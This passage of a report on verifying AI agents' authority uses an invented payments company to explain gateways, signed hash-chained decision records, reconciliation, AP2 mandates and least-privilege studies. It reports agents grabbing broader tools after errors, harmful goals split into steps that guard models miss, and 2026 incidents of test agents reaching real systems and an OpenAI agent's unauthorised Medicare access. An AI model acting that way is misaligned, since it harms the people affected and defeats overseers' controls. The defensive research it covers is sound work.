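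Their proofs also assume that every acquisition and every later use passes through the broker. This is the same kind of assumption as *L* ⊆ *G*, and the proofs can't establish it. Dropping the restriction to known kinds of resource would not work either, because no program can decide, for every possible system, whether someone could eventually acquire a particular right. The invented company has an easier solution because its agent doesn't need to sign up for anything. The company can withhold the sign-up tools and ask the bank to accept new connections only after two people approve them.

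### Evidence that has stopped applying

Once a new route exists, the negative tests from March are still accurate but no longer support a claim about every route. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes this distinction the basis for deciding how much an agent may do. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

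where *X*ₜ is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that time. When evidence drops out, the agent's authority shrinks according to a policy set in advance. When new evidence arrives it can grow again, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has declared.

Shajari's main example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the tests are still valid for calm markets but don't cover the new conditions, so the agent may have to trade smaller amounts or ask for approval, even though nobody has changed it. The invented company could apply this idea when it connects a second bank by keeping the agent's limit for payments through that bank at zero until the negative tests have passed there too.

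Each change in authority raises a counter, which Shajari calls the authority epoch, and every approval records the counter's value at the time. An order approved under epoch 41 may still be in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's limit and raises the counter to 42. The enforcement point then refuses the old approval, and the order needs a new one. If the gateway approved a transfer at eleven and the director withdrew the agent's authority at noon, the same method would stop the transfer from leaving in the nightly file, provided something checks the number when the file leaves.

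Zabolotnii tested a similar idea on 18 written sequences of events. A version of the contract that tied each approval to the exact state the reviewer had seen gave the expected result in all 18, while a version that kept old approvals after a change did so in 13. The same author wrote the contract and the expected results, so the test shows only that the contract is consistent with its own specification.

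The evidence for Shajari's method is also limited. The prototype covers only trading and uses a simulated broker, and a local gateway refused outdated orders before they reached the broker. Shajari did not test whether the method can stop an order if the authority changes just as the broker carries it out. The counter also moves only when the system detects a change that matters, so it stays at 41 if a clerk connects the second bank without telling anyone.

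## Records that tie each executed action to its authority

If a clerk pays a supplier through that second bank, the payment will appear on the bank's statement but not in the gateway's log. Negative tests show which transfers could get out on the day of the test. With good records, the company can also find out which transfers did get out over six months and whether anyone had authorised them. To do this, it must store enough about each decision and get its list of payments from a separate source.

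### What a decision record has to contain

A decision record stores what the agent requested, the authority and rule version that applied, and what the enforcement point decided. It should contain enough for an outsider to repeat the decision without asking anyone at the company. The table shows the record for the €48,000 request that the invented company's gateway refused on 14 November.

| Field | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
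|---|---|---|
| Requester | Accounts department, daily invoice run | Nobody can tell whose task the agent was doing |
| Agent identity | Payments agent, with the number of its own credential | The request could have come from any person or program |
| Delegation | The director's signed statement, valid until 31 December | An outsider can't check that the agent had any authority |
| Exact parameters | Supplier, account number, €48,000, invoice number | An outsider can't apply the limits |
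| Values looked up | Account number in the supplier's record; €9,600 already released that day | An outsider can't repeat the payee check or the daily total |
| Rule version | 7 | An outsider might apply the draft version 8 |
| Approval | None | An approved exception looks like a breach |
| Outcome | Refused on amount and payee | An outsider has no result to compare with |
| Time | 14 November, 10:42 | An outsider can't check the expiry date |

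The values a check looks up are easy to leave out of the record. If the record only points to the supplier's file and someone updates that file in December, an auditor who repeats the payee check in January may get a different answer. The company also has to keep every old version of the rules.

Infosecurity Magazine recommends a similar record, with the decision, policy version, relevant inputs and any human approval. An auditor can rerun the gateway's rules on the stored values and should get the same refusal. Rerunning the agent may give a different result because its output is partly random. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May workshop identified this randomness as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. The company should therefore store the agent's actual tool call and the invoice it had just read.

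Two of the fields may prove less than they seem to. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If the payments agent logs in as a clerk, the record will name the clerk instead of the agent. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Even then, many access keys work for whoever presents them, so the record may identify the key but not who used it. The approval field is also weak evidence if the person approved without thinking.

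### Chaining and signing the records

If the gateway writes its records to an ordinary file, anyone who can edit the file can change the history. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the records in order, let *H* be a cryptographic hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of text. Starting from a fixed value *h*₀, the gateway calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

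*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Suppose someone changes the amount in record 500 of a log with 1,203 records. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different value for *h*₅₀₀, and therefore for every later hash, and will know that something has changed.

But the hash function is public, so the person who changed the amount can also recalculate the last 704 hashes and store the new values. The file is then consistent again, and only someone who kept the original final hash can detect the change. The gateway should therefore send its latest hash to the auditor every evening. The hash doesn't show her any payments, but she can use it later to check whether any record up to that point has been changed.

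The gateway adds a digital signature by signing each hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that value. An intruder who can edit the file but has no access to the private key can't sign a new history, but the company could if its staff can use the key.

Anyone who steals a key can use it as its owner would. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens for government e-mail accounts. They took more than 60,000 e-mails from one agency.

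The table shows whether a later check would reveal various kinds of tampering.

| What someone does | Chain only | Chain with every hash signed | Latest hash also sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a record but not the hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a record and recalculates the hashes, without the key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same with the key | No | No | Yes |
| Deletes the last ten records | No | No | Yes |
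| Writes a false record in the first place | No | No | No |
| Makes a payment without writing a record | No | No | No |

The last column applies only to records that the auditor's latest hash covers. Someone with the key could still rewrite today's records before the evening.

Even with all three protections, the auditor knows only that nobody altered the records after she received the hash. If a thief had already changed the supplier's account number, the gateway would have recorded a false match, and the chain would preserve that false record. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes storing every decision under its hash and describes such records as "immutable and tamper-evident". "Tamper-evident" is accurate, but "immutable" is too strong, because a hash does not stop anyone from changing or deleting a record.

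### One transfer without a permit

Suppose the gateway's log for January to June contains 198 refusals, all correctly chained and signed. The log would look the same if a clerk had also paid ten suppliers through the old bank login, because those payments would not have passed through the gateway. Even a longer list of refusals wouldn't rule out payments by other routes.

The auditor can find such payments by reconciliation, matching two independent lists entry by entry. For June, the bank lists 1,204 transfers out of the company's account, and the gateway has 1,203 permits, which are decision records that released a payment. The auditor matches them by payment reference and checks that the account, amount and currency also agree. One transfer has no matching permit. Somebody sent it, €7,300 to an approved supplier, through the staff web session on 17 June.

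This transfer is the finding because the gateway has no record of a decision to release it. A program that only compared the bank's ledger with the payment rules would have passed the transfer, because it was below the limit and went to an approved account.

Comparing only the totals would not be enough. If *T* is the set of transfers and *P* the set of permits, then

|*T*| − |*P*| = |*T* ∖ *P*| − |*P* ∖ *T*|

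where *T* ∖ *P* contains the transfers without a permit and *P* ∖ *T* the permits that never became transfers. A difference of one could mean one transfer without a permit, or four such transfers and three permits that the bank never carried out. Even equal totals could hide a missing permit.

The auditor should first look for an ordinary explanation. A payment that the gateway released late on 31 May might appear in the bank's June list, and its permit would then be in the May log. If she finds no permit there, a clerk in a hurry may have bypassed the gateway, or the agent may have used the password saved on its server. The bank records only which login was used, so she may not be able to tell which happened. Either way, the claim that every transfer passes through the gateway is false. The finance director's statement is also false, unless a clerk made the payment with separate authority.

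If every transfer had matched, the director could say that no transfer left this account in June without a permit. That is weaker than her claim that none *could* have left, because an open but unused route leaves no entry at the bank. Matching also doesn't show that the permits were right, which the auditor can check separately by rerunning the rules on all 1,203 records.

Haryanto's untested design includes a "no orphan action" rule, which forbids any action that the system has not approved under a current mandate. The €7,300 transfer is an orphan in this sense. The company could never have discovered the transfer from the gateway's own records, however carefully it kept them.

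### Where the second list must come from

The second list must come from a system that neither the agent nor the company operating it can write to. If the auditor used a copy of the bank statement stored on the agent's server, whoever made the extra payment could delete it from the copy, and the lists would match. An engineer who can edit both the gateway's log and the company's payment database could also make the lists match. A list taken directly from the bank qualifies because the company can send orders to the bank but can't edit its ledger. If the auditor doubts the ledger itself, a SOC report on the bank may help.

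Other actions may have no such outside list. If an agent deletes customer records from the company's own database, the best list may be the database's change log. The company could immediately copy that log to storage run by a different team. Even then, the log is weaker evidence than a bank's ledger, because a manager in charge of both teams could have both copies changed.

### Google's signed mandates

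When an agent shops for a consumer, the evidence is spread over several companies. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to connect it. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes what happens when a user wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100:

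1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a screen run by ordinary software shows them to the user. Once the user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the software signs two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
2. When the price falls, the shop signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates for this particular purchase. Both contain the hash of the shop's checkout, which ties them to the same order.
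4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the user's conditions and issues a payment token. The shop checks the order in the same way.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with the hash of the mandate it answers.

If the user later disputes the order, an investigator can recalculate the hashes and compare the closed mandates with the user's conditions. If the shop changed the price afterwards, its checkout would have a different hash. Ordinary software has to do all the checking, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

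The evidence is weaker when the agent's provider signs in place of the user, which is permitted. The signature then proves only that the provider claimed the user had agreed. AP2 prohibits an agent from reusing an open mandate for a second order while the first may still go through. A shop that sees only its own orders can't check this, so another party, such as the company that holds the payment details, would have to track the mandate's use.

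AP2 does not yet fit the invented company's payments. The current version supports cards, but real-time bank transfers are still planned. It also doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another. Eco dates the latest release, version 0.2.0, to April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, has since taken over standardizing AP2.

### The shirt that nobody asked the agent to buy

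*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, August 2026) describes a gap in the evidence that can remain even when every company's records are accurate. For example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the task.

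This happens because the permission outlasts the task. The user may have given the agent access to the shop account weeks earlier, and the access token still works. The instruction not to buy stays in the provider's system, so the shop receives a valid token and accepts the order.

Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user, the agent and the limits of the task. Every request would include a random task reference, which each company would record. This would link the companies' records, much as the payment reference links the gateway's permits to the bank's transfers. The shop would check the signed limits before accepting an order and would refuse this order.

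AP2 provides some of this, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. It also helps only where the shop insists on a mandate. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping, makes mandates compulsory, but only after both sides have agreed to use the extension. A shop that still accepts an ordinary login would sell the shirt as before, so the login is a way around the mandate.

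The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July, would require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require records that connect one company's systems to another's.

### NIST's project on agent identity

The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for delegation and for records of agents' actions. NIST had already started work on both. Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026). The project would apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practical guide with working examples. They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to connect that action to a human authorisation.

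Another of its questions was how to make agents log their own actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. The enforcement point's log is more useful as evidence about a control, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably also record it wrongly.

The paper limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, and Luitel objected that this left out cases like the shirt. The NCCoE has since received about 650 responses and decided to cover consumer agents too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

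On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access. A tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter should record its actions. An auditor would also want the trail protected from the agent's operator, who may have more reason than the agent to hide a bad payment.

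NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments and lists a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The promised guide does not exist yet, so companies have to decide for themselves what their records should contain.

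### Stopping an action and explaining it later

The June reconciliation reveals the €7,300 transfer only after the money has gone. A working gateway with every other route closed would have stopped it, but if that gateway kept no records, the auditor would have little evidence that it had worked all year. The company therefore needs both the gateway and the records. The bank may be able to recover a payment, but good records can't make up for an open route when the harm is permanent, as when an agent has sent a secret to strangers.

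Records also help only if someone looks at them. An extra payment could go unnoticed for weeks if the company reconciles monthly, but reconciling every morning could let it call the bank the next day. The delay can be longer when the affected organisation relies on others to tell it, as when Services Australia learned in September of an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access in June.

### Privacy, retention and inspection

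Complete records contain a lot of private information. The invented company's log would include suppliers' bank details and perhaps the full text of e-mails that the agent read. Luitel warns that even a random task reference can let someone follow a person's activity across services, and recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved.

Hashing a private value doesn't always hide it, because anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match. AP2 reduces this risk for the checkout by requiring a type of signature that includes a random element. Two identical orders then have different hashes, so a list of hashes prepared in advance won't reveal a match.

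Hash chains make deletion difficult. Suppose a self-employed supplier asks the company to erase her bank details. Removing them from an old record would break the chain. The company could instead store the details separately and put only a hash of them in the chain, calculated with a random value called a salt. It could later delete both the details and the salt, and the chain would still verify. But nobody could then repeat the payee check for that payment, so the company should not delete them before the auditor has finished auditing that year.

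The same technique can limit what each inspector sees. In AP2, a signer can hash fields separately, each with its own salt, and sign the hashes. The holder then reveals only the fields each reader needs, and the reader checks them against the signed hashes. The invented company could use this to show its insurer the amount, rule version and outcome of every decision without showing any account numbers.

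Not every agent justifies this much effort. Infosecurity Magazine suggests keeping less information about an agent that summarises public documents than about one that can move money. A very detailed log is also a risk. NIST notes that logs often contain unprotected access keys, so an employee with permission to read the gateway's log might find a working bank password.

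## Harm done by actions that were authorised

On 2 December, the invented company's agent paid five invoices of €9,900 each for pallets that never arrived. A warehouse employee who was authorised to order packing materials had raised five purchase orders with his cousin's firm, an approved supplier. He recorded each order as delivered, and his cousin sent forged invoices to match. Each invoice agreed with its order and delivery record, so the agent requested the transfers to the account on file.

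The five fraudulent payments pass all six checks at the gateway. Each is below €10,000, and the day's total of €49,500 is below the daily limit of €50,000. The bank's list matches the gateway's permits, the hash chain is intact, and an auditor who reruns the rules gets the same five decisions. That afternoon the gateway refuses only honest suppliers' invoices, because the fraud has left only €500 of the daily limit.

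The finance director can still truthfully say that no transfer left without authority. But these five transfers harmed the company even though the declared authority covered them. Evidence about the gateway can't rule out harmful transfers of this kind, because the gateway checks only whether a transfer is authorised.

### Authority broader than the task

The director set one limit for all suppliers because that was simple. This allowed the agent to pay the cousin's firm almost €50,000 in a day, although the firm had never billed more than €2,000 a month.

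Accounts and automated workflows often have more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. The extra permissions remain in place because they are rarely used and so cause no harm, but an agent that misreads its task might use them as soon as it is deployed.

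Whether an agent has too much authority depends on its task. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an agent that analyses a code repository and sends its report to an outside address, which is excessive if the user wanted only the analysis but proper if the user asked for the report to be sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to set permissions for the current task instead of giving an agent lasting ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is more practical for agents than for employees, because software can work out the permissions an agent needs from the text of its task.

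Models do not reliably choose the narrower option themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow powers and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. They made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to test whether the model would try again or switch to a broader tool.

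Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A company that tests its agent only while every service is working would therefore miss most of this behaviour.

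The ranking of models is less certain than the pattern, because the original test shuffled the tools without a fixed order and different models may have seen them in different positions (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). Newer models also have the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes FORTIS, a benchmark that found substantial excess privilege in ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In another benchmark, AuthBench, models asked to set permissions in advance both withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't. Making a model more cautious in general would address only the unneeded access.

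Some tasks have no single smallest grant of permissions that would let an agent complete them. Suppose an agent has to find out when a certain e-mail arrived. Permission to read everything in that one mailbox would be enough, and so would permission to read only the dates and subject lines in all mailboxes, but neither contains the other. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's Graph tables had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of those from Google's.

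Xu also offered six leading models a choice of grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked one that couldn't be narrowed further. This is far better than the results of Yang and colleagues might suggest, perhaps because choosing from a list is easier than coping with a failing tool. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small on all four of Xu's measures of size. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right, because someone has to decide whether access to one full mailbox is worse than access to the subject lines in everyone's mailboxes.

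### Rules that miss what their author meant

The director wanted the agent to pay for goods that the company had received. Her rule requires a delivery record, which usually matches what the company has received but didn't on 2 December. Automated analysis of the rule could not have revealed this gap, because nobody had written down what she intended.

Zabolotnii's blind test showed that the gap can be wide even when the author states the intention clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a similar problem with rules in everyday language, such as "never delete anything". Software has to work out which tools such a rule covers, so Yan had a language model sort 120 tools into categories from their names, descriptions and input fields.

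In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the software asked the user about tools the model was unsure of, the share of tools that should have been covered but could run without review fell to 11%, and needless interruptions rose to 7%. The model made the remaining mistakes with confidence. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so an ordinary collection might produce fewer errors. However, nobody wrote tool descriptions to mislead the model, as an attacker might.

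### False facts and correct rules

Even a rule that is exactly what its author meant can produce the wrong result if a record it uses is false. The company's gateway looks up deliveries itself instead of relying on the agent's report. This protects against a confused or manipulated agent, but not against false entries by the employee who records the deliveries.

Facts can also go out of date. Zabolotnii describes an agent that prepares a medication order from an old list of the patient's medicines. A permission system could allow every tool call, because the agent is allowed to read the list and draft orders. A check on the list's age would catch this, but it would not have caught the pallet fraud, because those delivery records were new. To catch that fraud, the company needs a second source of evidence from someone who doesn't gain from the payment, such as a stock count by somebody from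 another department.

### Harmless steps that add up

Some harm occurs only when permitted actions are combined. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read customers' personal data and send e-mail. Each permission has good uses, but reading the data and then e-mailing it to an outsider is a breach.

No rule that looks at one call at a time can prevent this without also blocking useful work. Let *p*(*s*) be true if the rule permits step *s*. A sequence of steps then passes whenever

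*p*(*s*₁) and *p*(*s*₂) and … and *p*(*s*ₙ)

If the rule permits the reading by itself and the e-mail by itself, it permits one after the other. To stop the combination, the check needs information about what the agent did earlier or where the contents of the e-mail came from.

Two benchmarks show how little a model can detect from individual steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks into smaller ones and gives each small task separately to three guard models (language models trained to recognise unsafe requests). The guard models labelled about 97% of the small tasks harmless. The small tasks were designed to appear harmless, so this result mainly confirms that such tasks are easy to construct.

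*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also measured how detection changes when a guard sees more of the sequence. Its benchmark has 2,653 cases in which a harmful goal is spread over steps that look like routine computer work. Given only the first step, four guard models flagged fewer than 5% of cases. Given all the steps, the best flagged 27% and the other three 15% to 17%. A guard therefore needs the history, but may still fail to recognise the harm once it has it.

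The agents often completed the work. Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-Coder, did so in 73.6% of cases. These figures come mostly from openly available models, and another language model judged the outcomes. The judge model had been told the harmful goal, and it counted between 23% and 34% of one model's runs as harmful after only the first step. Either some first steps were less harmless than intended, or being given the goal influenced its judgements.

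An agent can do harm by combining information it is allowed to read, even if it sends nothing out. Suppose an agent is allowed to see total salaries for any group of staff but no individual's salary. It learns that a team of five earns €300,000 and that the team without its manager earns €210,000. By subtracting one permitted total from the other, it can work out that the manager earns €90,000. Statisticians have long known that databases can be attacked this way. Surapani and colleagues warn that agents make the problem worse because people use them to combine information from calendars, messages and records.

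### Why combined actions are hard to limit

Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of two principal unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. They rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. The family that tracks where information flows and the family that records where it came from each provided partial coverage of this requirement, and the other eight provided none. It was the only requirement for which no family rated above partial. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements about the literature they reviewed, but two researchers rated independently before comparing results.

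Limiting what an agent learns is harder than limiting what it spends. Payments can be added up, but the harm in learning a new fact depends on what the agent already knows. The second salary total reveals nothing to someone who hasn't seen the first, so counting a fixed amount of harm for each question wouldn't work. Databases can refuse risky combinations of queries or add random noise to the answers, but Surapani and colleagues point out that these methods don't carry over directly to an agent that draws on many changing sources and reasons about them in ordinary language.

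Another obstacle is that there are too many combinations of tools for anyone to review them all. An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 59,280 ordered sequences of three different tools, even ignoring what the tools are used on. Most combinations are harmless, and a pair that is harmful in one task may be necessary in another. A payroll agent, for instance, has to read salary data and then send it to an outside payroll firm.

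Somebody must also decide how far back the history should go and whose actions it should include. Two facts might reach the agent a month apart, or reach two agents that later exchange messages. If an agent summarises a confidential document, the software may lose track of which sentences in the summary came from the document. If the software instead treats everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential, the agent soon can't write to anyone.

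### What approvers let through

Many companies would send doubtful cases to a person. Yan tested this approach with 113 people in the United States who had no background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions: 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

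The table gives the percentage of people who approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action themselves | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
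| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21 | 30 | 48 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |
| All seven | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |

The screening model correctly referred all seven actions to the user, but people still approved almost half of them. People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the action when asked.

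The last column somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But when actions that rules automatically blocked or allowed are included, 60% of the unrequested actions in that group still went ahead. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was statistically reliable when compared with the group that approved everything, but not with the screening group.

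Nobody could lose money in the simulation, and a session took about 11 minutes, so the rates may not carry over to a finance department. Some approvals were probably also sensible, since a call to the airport does little harm. The study is better evidence that an approval doesn't show the action was part of the task than it is of how often such approvals happen at work. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

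Fatigue makes approval weaker over time. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work with software described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. One had refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and did not know whether it still respected the refusal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not which files the command would change.

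In the invented company, sending the five pallet invoices to the director would have achieved little, because she would have seen an approved supplier, the right account and three matching documents.

### Harm done by words alone

An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. Suppose a driver asks the company's assistant how to clean up a chemical spill, and it recommends a product that reacts with the chemical. Or suppose the payments agent wrongly tells the director that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, and she cancels the contract. The driver and the director act on their own authority, so the gateway has no request to refuse and the records show no improper action.

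The company could treat every reply as a protected action and check it before sending it. For a few subjects, a fixed rule may be enough, such as passing all questions about chemicals to the safety officer. In general, though, the checker would have to judge whether the advice is true and safe for that reader. This requires another language model or an expert, and the company would need to measure how often either is wrong.

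When an agent gives bad advice, the fault is in its words and the record of its tool calls shows nothing wrong, so testers who score only the calls would miss it. Cartagena and Teixeira counted the reverse cases, where the fault was in the tool calls.

### Cumulative limits and session context

The simplest remedy for the pallet fraud is another running total. With a limit of €15,000 a month for each supplier, the gateway would have paid the first invoice and refused the other four. The cousins could still take €9,900 every month, or €118,800 a year, and twice that with a second firm. The limit would also delay payments to honest suppliers in a busy month. It works only if a single program keeps the total across every agent and every route to the bank. It doesn't prevent harm that isn't measured in money.

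Errico's specification, AARM, covers more kinds of combination. An AARM system intercepts each action and keeps a history of the session, including the user's original request, earlier actions and the data they touched. It then compares the proposed action with fixed rules and with that history. Errico distinguishes four kinds of action:

- Some are always forbidden, such as deleting a live production database.
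- Some are normally allowed but become forbidden in context, such as an outside e-mail just after the agent has read customers' data.
- Some are normally forbidden but become acceptable in context, such as deleting records after the user has said "clean up my test data".
- Some are too unclear to decide, and the system holds them until it has more information or a person has looked at them.

The last group is useful because it avoids forcing a yes-or-no decision when information is poor, but it also gives a tired reviewer more to read. Errico's specification is a set of requirements for others to build to, so it is not evidence that a working system would classify actions correctly. Deciding whether an action fits what the user wanted will often require a language model, and Feng and colleagues' guard models did poorly at a similar task.

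Session context would probably not have stopped the pallet fraud. The user asked the agent to pay matched invoices, and it did. If each daily run counts as a new session and the cousin sends one invoice a day, no session contains anything unusual.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The warehouse employee could both order pallets and record their arrival, a weakness that an auditor would probably have noticed. If someone else had been responsible for recording deliveries, he would have needed an accomplice inside the company.

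*AgentCap* (2026) applies this idea to agents with rules that prevent an agent from holding a dangerous pair of permissions at the same time. The payments agent could have permission to change supplier records or to request transfers, but not both. The rules are handwritten for each area of work, so they still allow any dangerous pair that nobody thought of. A ban on holding two permissions at once also requires a record of the permissions an agent has already held. Without one, an agent could change a supplier's record, give up that permission and then request the transfer.

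Two agents that split a job may be less independent than they seem. If both run on the same model, the same forged document may fool both. If they can exchange messages, one may persuade the other.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) tries to identify how agents could influence one another before they start running. Least privilege limits what an agent can do directly, while least autonomy also considers what other agents might do under its influence. For example, an agent that can't read a confidential file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it.

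Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), departments at depth 1 and so on. If *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two resources, the distance between actions on them is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. For two different resources in the finance department, *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.5, the distance is 1.5 × 1/8, or about 0.19. For one resource in finance and one in the warehouse, *D* is 0 and the distance is 0.75.

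Agent A counts as able to influence agent B if they have a point of contact and the largest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold that the company chooses. They have a point of contact if A can write something that B reads or if they can exchange messages. When the contact is through a shared resource, the relevant actions are everything A can write and everything B can read.

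Suppose the invented company gives its warehouse an agent that records deliveries. The payments agent reads those records, so the two agents have a point of contact. The payments agent also reads supplier records in finance, which gives a distance of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.25, the analysis flags the connection and adds the payments agent's transfers to the effects the warehouse agent might cause. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could easily have missed that whoever controls delivery records has some control over payments.

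The analysis shows where influence is possible, not that it has occurred or would succeed. Parisel leaves the threshold to the company and describes the method as an addition to ordinary access control. A low threshold might connect nearly every agent in a company that shares many files, while a high one might miss the connection that matters. The graph only joins different agents, so it shows no connection for a single agent that can both read customer data and send e-mail. The company also has to decide what to do about a marked connection, since the payments agent needs delivery records to do its job.

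### Conduct within the limits

The company can use control evidence to establish that it could lose at most €50,000 a day to payments within the agent's authority, but not to predict how much of that it will lose. When the five invoices arrive, the agent may request all the payments, or it may ask why a supplier that usually bills €2,000 a month has suddenly billed €49,500. The gateway permits either action, so the loss depends on what the agent does.

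The company can only find this out by testing the agent's behaviour. Its testers could prepare 100 days of invoices that pass every check, include something each day that a careful clerk would question, and count how often the agent raises it with a person. They should mix in ordinary busy days, because an agent that questions everything would soon exhaust its reviewers. Each test has to cover a whole day, since the warning sign in the pallet fraud was the five invoices together.

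The testers should also use the company's own software around the model. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, the same model completed harmful work in 57.8% of cases in one agent program and 74.7% in another. The testers should make some tools fail as well, because Yang and colleagues saw models try to use broader powers mostly after errors. They found that instructions in the prompt helped only a little in that situation, whereas further training reduced the behaviour substantially. The company can't retrain a model it rents, but it can choose one that does better on these tests.

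## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about each kind of evidence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were each measuring how well models could hack, and learnt by accident what their test agents would do when they couldn't finish a task as intended. Some exercises were impossible or wrongly set up, and agents looking for another way ended up acting against real companies and people. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal in June, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learnt of it only in September.

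These incidents were not experiments, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. They are more useful for checking what people had assumed about a boundary, what evidence they had that it would hold, and who noticed when it failed.

### Three tests that reached real systems

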